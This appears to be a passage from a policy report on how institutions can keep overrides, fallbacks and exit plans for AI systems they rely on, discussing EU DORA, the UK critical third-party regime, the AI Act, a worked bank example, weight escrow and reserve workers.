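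Takeover drills belong in a simulator. Bainbridge warned against making a live system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it from the operator, who then takes over only when it is beyond control.

Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work. This training is easy to cut, like any fallback that is rarely used.

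### Work that people could never do

Drills can preserve a skill only if people had it to begin with. If the Minor Planet Center's staff had split the observations it received in 2025 equally, each person would have had to check about one every two seconds throughout the working year. No forecaster could calculate a 15-day global forecast by hand, let alone 51 of them.

People are similarly limited in checking a computer's results. Bainbridge pointed out that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and uses more information, the person can't check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the institution brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, it can't rely on that same judgement to decide which results to accept.

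The fallback then has to be either another system, such as a physics-based weather model or a second program for calculating impacts, or a reduced service. In 2025 an average of 17 objects a day appeared on the Minor Planet Center's confirmation page. If the software that checks observations failed, staff might be able to keep up with the few that looked most dangerous and leave the rest for later. They would need to agree beforehand on how to choose those few, and they could practise doing it.

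Some failures happen too fast even for this. For a process that can fail within seconds, Bainbridge advised building a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

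## Legal duties to keep an override and an exit

Some governments require a fallback by law, because one that is rarely used is easy to cut. Financial firms in the EU must have a tested plan for leaving a technology supplier, and Britain places duties on the suppliers themselves. The EU's AI Act will require that people be able to override certain AI systems. None of these laws ensures that a whole industry could change models at once.

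| Law | Whom it binds | Override | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms and their most important suppliers | No specific duty | A tested exit plan for critical functions |
| UK critical third-party regime | Suppliers that the Treasury designates | No specific duty | Suppliers must prepare for an orderly end to their service |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Makers of high-risk AI systems, with related duties for users | People must be able to override and stop the system | Backup systems are optional |

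The two financial regimes mostly deal with cloud computing and other conventional software, but they also cover AI that firms buy as a service. People write the exit plans, run the tests and inspect the suppliers.

### Exit plans in EU finance

DORA has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, fund managers and most other financial firms in the EU. It covers digital services that a firm uses on a continuing basis, which includes access to an AI model on a supplier's servers. Its strictest duties concern "critical or important functions", whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances or interrupt its services. For these, a firm must:

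- consider before signing a contract whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and whether the firm already relies heavily on it or on companies connected to it
- write an exit plan that identifies alternatives and explains how to move the work and the data
- agree on a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service
- test the plan and review it periodically.

The firm must be able to leave its supplier without interrupting its business or giving its customers a worse service. This is a demanding standard, but DORA requires only that firms test their exit plans "sufficiently". Firms must test their wider continuity plans at least once a year, but nothing explicitly requires them to move live work to another supplier. A bank could have its managers talk through the plan without finding out whether the second supplier's system works.

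Outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

The European Banking Authority closed a related gap in September 2026 with guidelines on suppliers of other services. Mondaq's *Beyond Outsourcing* explains that the guidelines also require an exit strategy for critical functions, and that firms must not become "empty shells". For example, a bank that hired an outside company to assess all its loans would still need enough staff of its own to judge that company's work.

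### Suppliers under EU oversight

DORA also puts the most important suppliers under the direct oversight of the EU's three financial supervisory authorities. To choose them, the authorities started with the registers of technology contracts that firms must keep, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They then assessed how much damage a supplier's failure would do and how easily firms could replace that supplier. A supplier has six weeks to object before its designation becomes final, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*

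The first list, published on 18 November 2025, has 19 companies. They sell cloud services, data centres, networks and financial technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* mentions Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but the list names the subsidiaries that run their European cloud businesses.

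Authorities that oversee a cloud company gain little control over the models it resells. For example, customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft lost access to Fable 5 even though nothing was wrong with those companies' clouds.

The authorities can demand information, inspect a supplier and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses to cooperate with an inspection, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. They can't force a supplier to follow a recommendation, but as a last resort national supervisors can order financial firms to suspend their use of the service or end their contracts. Using that power would be dangerous unless the firms' exit plans worked.

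Most of the largest cloud companies are American. DORA bars firms from using a designated supplier from outside the EU unless the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. Even so, the authorities' control over cloud companies could be limited, according to *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026). A European subsidiary can open its records to an inspector, but it probably can't keep a service running if its American parent has to shut it down.

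### The British regime

In Britain, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, and the Bank of England and two other regulators oversee them. The rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but bound nobody until 13 July 2026, when the first designations began, covering the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (National Law Review, *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). As in the EU, none of the designated companies mainly develops AI models.

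The second group includes BlackRock's risk system Aladdin, according to Reuters' *Le Royaume-Uni désigne la plateforme Aladdin de BlackRock et Bloomberg*. BlackRock is not on the EU's list, possibly because DORA exempts financial firms that supply technology to other financial firms.

Regulators will mainly check whether Aladdin keeps running, so they may not notice if a shared risk system runs without interruption but gives fifty funds the same wrong figure.

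DORA requires customers to plan their exit from a supplier, and the British rules also require the supplier to prepare for it. A designated supplier must be ready to transfer its service in an orderly way and return its customers' data, regardless of why the service ends. The regulators can make and enforce rules for suppliers. Their harshest sanction is to bar a supplier from serving financial firms, but this could cause the disruption the regime is meant to prevent.

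Oversight covers only those of a supplier's services that matter to the whole financial system. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* reports that the government expects to designate only a few suppliers. Some suppliers already have fallbacks. Form3, a payment processor, runs on several clouds at once, which it says keeps payments moving if one fails. This doesn't protect against an error in Form3's own software, which presumably runs on all of them.

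### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act concerns the AI system itself. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- interpret its output and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much
- ignore, override or reverse its output
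- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The institution that uses the system must give this job to people with the training and authority to do it.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, to be protected against attacks such as tampering with the training data, and to withstand errors and faults as well as possible. Makers may meet the last requirement through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but the Act does not require a second system, let alone one that fails in different ways.

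As in the evacuation example, how useful a stop button is depends on the fallback. For this reason, *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails* (2026), an opinion piece in the Mail & Guardian, distinguishes human override from operational fallback.

Article 14 also leaves much of the detail to the maker and the user. Thapa and colleagues describe a common gap between principles such as human oversight and procedures that operators can carry out. Operators need to know who may switch to the fallback, what to record and how to undo a change while the service keeps running. Telling people to stay aware of over-trust is weak protection, given how pilots and doctors behave.

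### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act covers only part of the global functions:

| Use of AI | High-risk under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Safety component in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water | Yes |
| Safety component in road traffic or critical digital infrastructure | Yes |
| Assessing the creditworthiness of a person | Yes |
| Assessing a loan to a company | Not on the list |
| Trading shares | Not on the list |
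| Forecasting weather or warning of asteroids | Not on the list |

The term "safety component" may cover less than it seems to. The Act's introduction describes safety components in infrastructure as systems that protect equipment or people but that the service doesn't need in order to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. A grid company could argue that AI that chooses which power plants run is not a safety component because the service needs it. If that argument succeeded, the rule would not cover the systems a grid depends on most. A regulator could reply that the Act's binding definition also includes components whose failure would endanger people or property.

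None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the table. For AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The delay lets companies wait for technical standards that were not ready. It also means the duties will cover fewer systems, because the Act mostly exempts those already on the market when the duties begin, unless somebody significantly changes their design. Systems meant for public authorities eventually have to comply anyway. A private grid company that installs an AI system in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without having to meet Article 14.

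### A bank with five days' notice

Suppose a European bank uses one frontier model to analyse loan applications. On Monday the supplier announces that the model will stop working at the end of Friday. The bank's contract includes a transition period, as DORA requires, but the supplier can't honour that period because it is acting on a government order, as Anthropic was in June 2026.

For this bank, a useful exit plan would contain at least the following:

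| Part of the plan | What it says |
|---|---|
| Inventory | Every program that uses the model, including outside services that send it documents |
| Replacement | A second model that the bank has already approved, with instructions written for it |
| Fallback | A conventional scoring program and trained analysts |
| Authority | Who can order the switch, and who can if that person is away |
| Priorities | Which applications to handle first if there are too many |
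| Check | Old loans with known outcomes, to test the replacement's answers |
| Data | How to recover the bank's records and have the supplier delete its copies |

A realistic test would show whether the bank has enough people. Suppose it receives 600 applications a day and has 20 analysts who each work seven hours. With the model's help, an analyst needs ten minutes per application, so the team can handle 840 a day. Without it, each application takes an hour, so the team can handle only 140 and the other 460 wait.

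If approving a second model takes 20 working days, the bank will be without one for 15 days after the first stops. By then 6,900 applications will be waiting:

15 × (600 − 140) = 6,900

With the new model, the analysts can process 240 more each day than arrive, so they need another 29 working days to clear the backlog. Because the notice was only five days, the delays will last almost nine weeks.

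If a conventional scoring program could safely decide the simplest 420 applications a day, analysts would have to handle the other 180, and only 40 a day would be left waiting. After 15 days the backlog would be 600, which analysts could clear in less than three days once the second model was running. Both calculations assume that analysts can still do an application in an hour. If they are out of practice and need 90 minutes, they can handle only 93 a day, and a discussion in a meeting room would not reveal that they had slowed down.

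*The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails* recommends regular exercises in which part of the AI is unavailable, so that staff learn which decisions slow down and which work must stop. The bank could turn the model off for one branch for a day. Some customers would wait longer for an answer, but that is a minor inconvenience if the bank learns that its plan doesn't work.

The AI Act could slow the switch after December 2027. A bank that builds its own system for scoring personal loans would probably count as the system's maker, and would have to assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. Replacing the model inside the system may be a large enough change to require a new assessment. The bank could avoid this by including the second model in the original assessment, since the Act doesn't treat a planned change as a substantial modification.

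### When every bank chooses the same substitute

A bank can pass every test of its plan to switch AI models and still be unable to switch if other banks try at the same time. Suppose 40 banks use model A and another 40 use model B, all with the same computing needs. B's supplier has 20% spare computing capacity, enough for eight more banks. All 40 users of A name B as their substitute, and each successfully rehearses the switch on a different weekend. If A then becomes unavailable, all 80 banks will need B, which has capacity for only 48.

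DORA requires each firm to assess its own concentration risk, but that assessment doesn't show how many other firms have the same contingency plan. The Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026) explains that each firm in Britain also remains responsible for its own contingency planning.

EU supervisors would not need a new law to count how many banks have named the same alternative supplier, because the standard form for the register of contracts has a column for it. They could then ask some banks to choose another supplier or to pay for reserved capacity. Reserving capacity for all 40 banks would leave a lot of expensive computing idle, but reserving it for only the most urgent third of each bank's work would cost much less.

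Even with enough capacity, all 80 banks would still use the same model and make the same errors, and one government order could stop A and B at once. A bank that falls back on a conventional scoring program avoids both problems, although it may assess difficult loans less well.

### Limits and tests before deployment

Some proposals would go further than these laws. Thapa and colleagues, who work at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, recommend the "bounded deployment" described earlier for grid assistants in other infrastructure too. They also propose five criteria for judging safeguards:

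| Criterion | What an operator has to show |
|---|---|
| Time from detection to containment | People or software can limit the damage soon enough |
| Explanation | Staff can tell whether to accept the advice, reject it or switch to the fallback |
| Robustness | The system stays safe when several attacks or faults happen together |
| Supply chain | The operator knows where the model and data came from and can return to an earlier version |
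| Incident response | Staff can isolate the AI, preserve evidence and keep the service running |

The first is more demanding than the usual tests of how well software detects a fault. Suppose a monitor detects unsafe advice in two seconds, but an operator takes four minutes to confirm the alarm, a manager takes ten to approve the response, and disconnecting the assistant takes another two. Containment then takes 16 minutes, which could be fast enough for a problem with tomorrow's power plan but is far too slow for a voltage collapse like the one in Spain.

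Approving every action takes time and reduces the benefit of automation. Operators may also be unable to meet the supply-chain test, because suppliers keep the details of their models secret and the tools for listing a model's components are still immature. Thapa and colleagues present the criteria as a way to judge safeguards, not as a complete set of compliance rules. A regulator would still have to set the limits, such as how many minutes are allowed for each kind of failure.

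### Acting before dependence becomes expensive

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a US policy institute, argues that timing matters most. It compares AI with the internet, which utilities began connecting their systems to in the 1990s and through which they have been attacked ever since. Pendleton and colleagues want governments and companies to start applying established methods for adopting risky technology now, before reversing course becomes too expensive or impractical. They address the United States first but consider the advice relevant elsewhere.

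They also point out that AI helps to run the grid, while its data centres need electricity, water and telecommunications. A grid failure could therefore disable the tools meant to repair it. As AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in.

Early rules could also prove wrong, because the models change so quickly. This is a reasonable objection to detailed technical standards, but it is much weaker against duties to keep an inventory, train a backup team and rehearse an exit, which would be useful with any future model. Pendleton and colleagues think the AI investment boom is strong enough to bear the cost of such measures. They also acknowledge strong resistance to regulation in the United States, where many people want to secure the country's technological lead.

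### Designating AI as critical infrastructure

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants the US government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, like energy or water. ARI (2026) applies a test from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The assets must form a coherent sector whose disruption could do severe damage, existing rules must be inadequate, and the sector must benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

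Designating the AI sector as critical infrastructure would open up federal resources and tools for protecting it, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). The proposed sector would cover frontier models, data centres and specialised hardware. ARI wants CISA to lead the work, but the Commerce and Treasury departments already have important roles in AI policy, so choosing a lead agency could be difficult.

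In a commentary for SC Media, Travis Rosiek, a technology chief at the security company Rubrik, supports designation but doesn't want it to slow the use of AI. He fears that fixed checklists would quickly become obsolete, and recommends rehearsing model failures and planning for fast recovery. Rubrik sells recovery products, so he has a commercial interest in this advice, but the 2024 CrowdStrike outage gave that company's customers good reason to follow it.

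The larger weakness is that designation mostly protects AI suppliers from attack, and a well-protected supplier can still withdraw a model or release a faulty one. Designation would help a grid company more if it came with a duty to show that the grid can run without the supplier.

### Deposited models

A supplier could deposit a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with a neutral custodian. If the supplier went bankrupt or left the market, the custodian would release the weights to approved users. Companies have long made similar arrangements for the source code of conventional software.

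Storing a model's weights is cheap. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Running the model for a hospital or a grid company is much more expensive, because it requires specialised servers, the surrounding software and engineers who know how to use it. The custodian would have to start the model regularly to check that the deposit still worked.

Suppliers have a strong reason to object to depositing a model's weights, since a thief who copied them would have the whole model. A deposit would also help little if a government withdrew a model because it was dangerous, as the same order would probably cover the deposited copy. It would help most in a bankruptcy or a commercial dispute. Even then, the deposited model would no longer be updated and would fall behind new types of fraud or cyberattack, so users would need to treat it as a temporary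 measure until they could replace it.

### Public second systems and reserve workers

Governments can also pay for a second system themselves. Europe built the Galileo satellite navigation system partly to avoid depending on the American GPS. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, receivers that could use both systems kept working by using GPS.

Suppose a second system costs $200 million a year, and losing the first system without a backup would cost $10 billion. If b is again the share of failures that strike both, the second system pays for itself when the yearly chance of losing the first is higher than

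0.2 ÷ (10 × (1 − b))

If b is 10%, this is 2.2% a year, or about one failure in 45 years, and if b is 80%, it is 10% a year, or one failure in ten years. A government that paid for a second AI model trained on much the same data as the first could therefore waste most of the money it spent on the second.

Some second systems would be cheap. If a second office like the Minor Planet Center also had 14 staff at $200,000 each, the staff would cost $2.8 million a year, not counting computers and premises.

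Where people can realistically take over from AI, governments could pay them to stay ready. RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) proposes funded training places, payments to keep experienced workers, written procedures, and a reserve of people who take part in drills and renew their qualifications. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, US states had to call programmers out of retirement because their unemployment systems ran on COBOL, an old programming language few younger people had learned.

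RAND accepts that such redundancy is inefficient and compares it to backup generators. It argues that government has to organise the reserve because markets are better at cutting costs than at preserving capacity for emergencies. Students may also be reluctant to pay for years of training in a job that AI could take over, so the reserve would have to offer a reasonably secure income. Such a reserve would be useful for running a control room or assessing loans.

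### No authority above the states

No international body has a specific power to order a shared global system overridden or replaced. The Financial Stability Board can recommend practices to national authorities, and the asteroid warning network can share information, but neither can give orders to a supplier.

The EU comes closest, but only within its own territory. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market. The Act does not require a supplier to keep a model available for those who depend on it.

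The UN Security Council can bind governments when it finds a threat to international peace. In principle it could order them to shut down a dangerous system, but any of its five permanent members can veto such a decision. Those members include the United States and China, where most frontier models come from.

The UN has had an aviation agency since the 1940s, but the agency sets standards and can't ground aircraft, so countries make that decision separately. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019, China grounded the plane on 11 March and the United States did so two days later. Separate decisions worked reasonably well because each country could close its own airspace to the plane. A country could similarly block its own users' access to a shared AI service, but it couldn't correct the model for everyone else or make the supplier keep it running.

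Countries jointly control a system they own together. The member states of the European weather centre are represented on its Council, which can decide to keep the physics-based model or to stop using the learned one. Countries that rely on a private company's model have only their contracts and national laws to control it.
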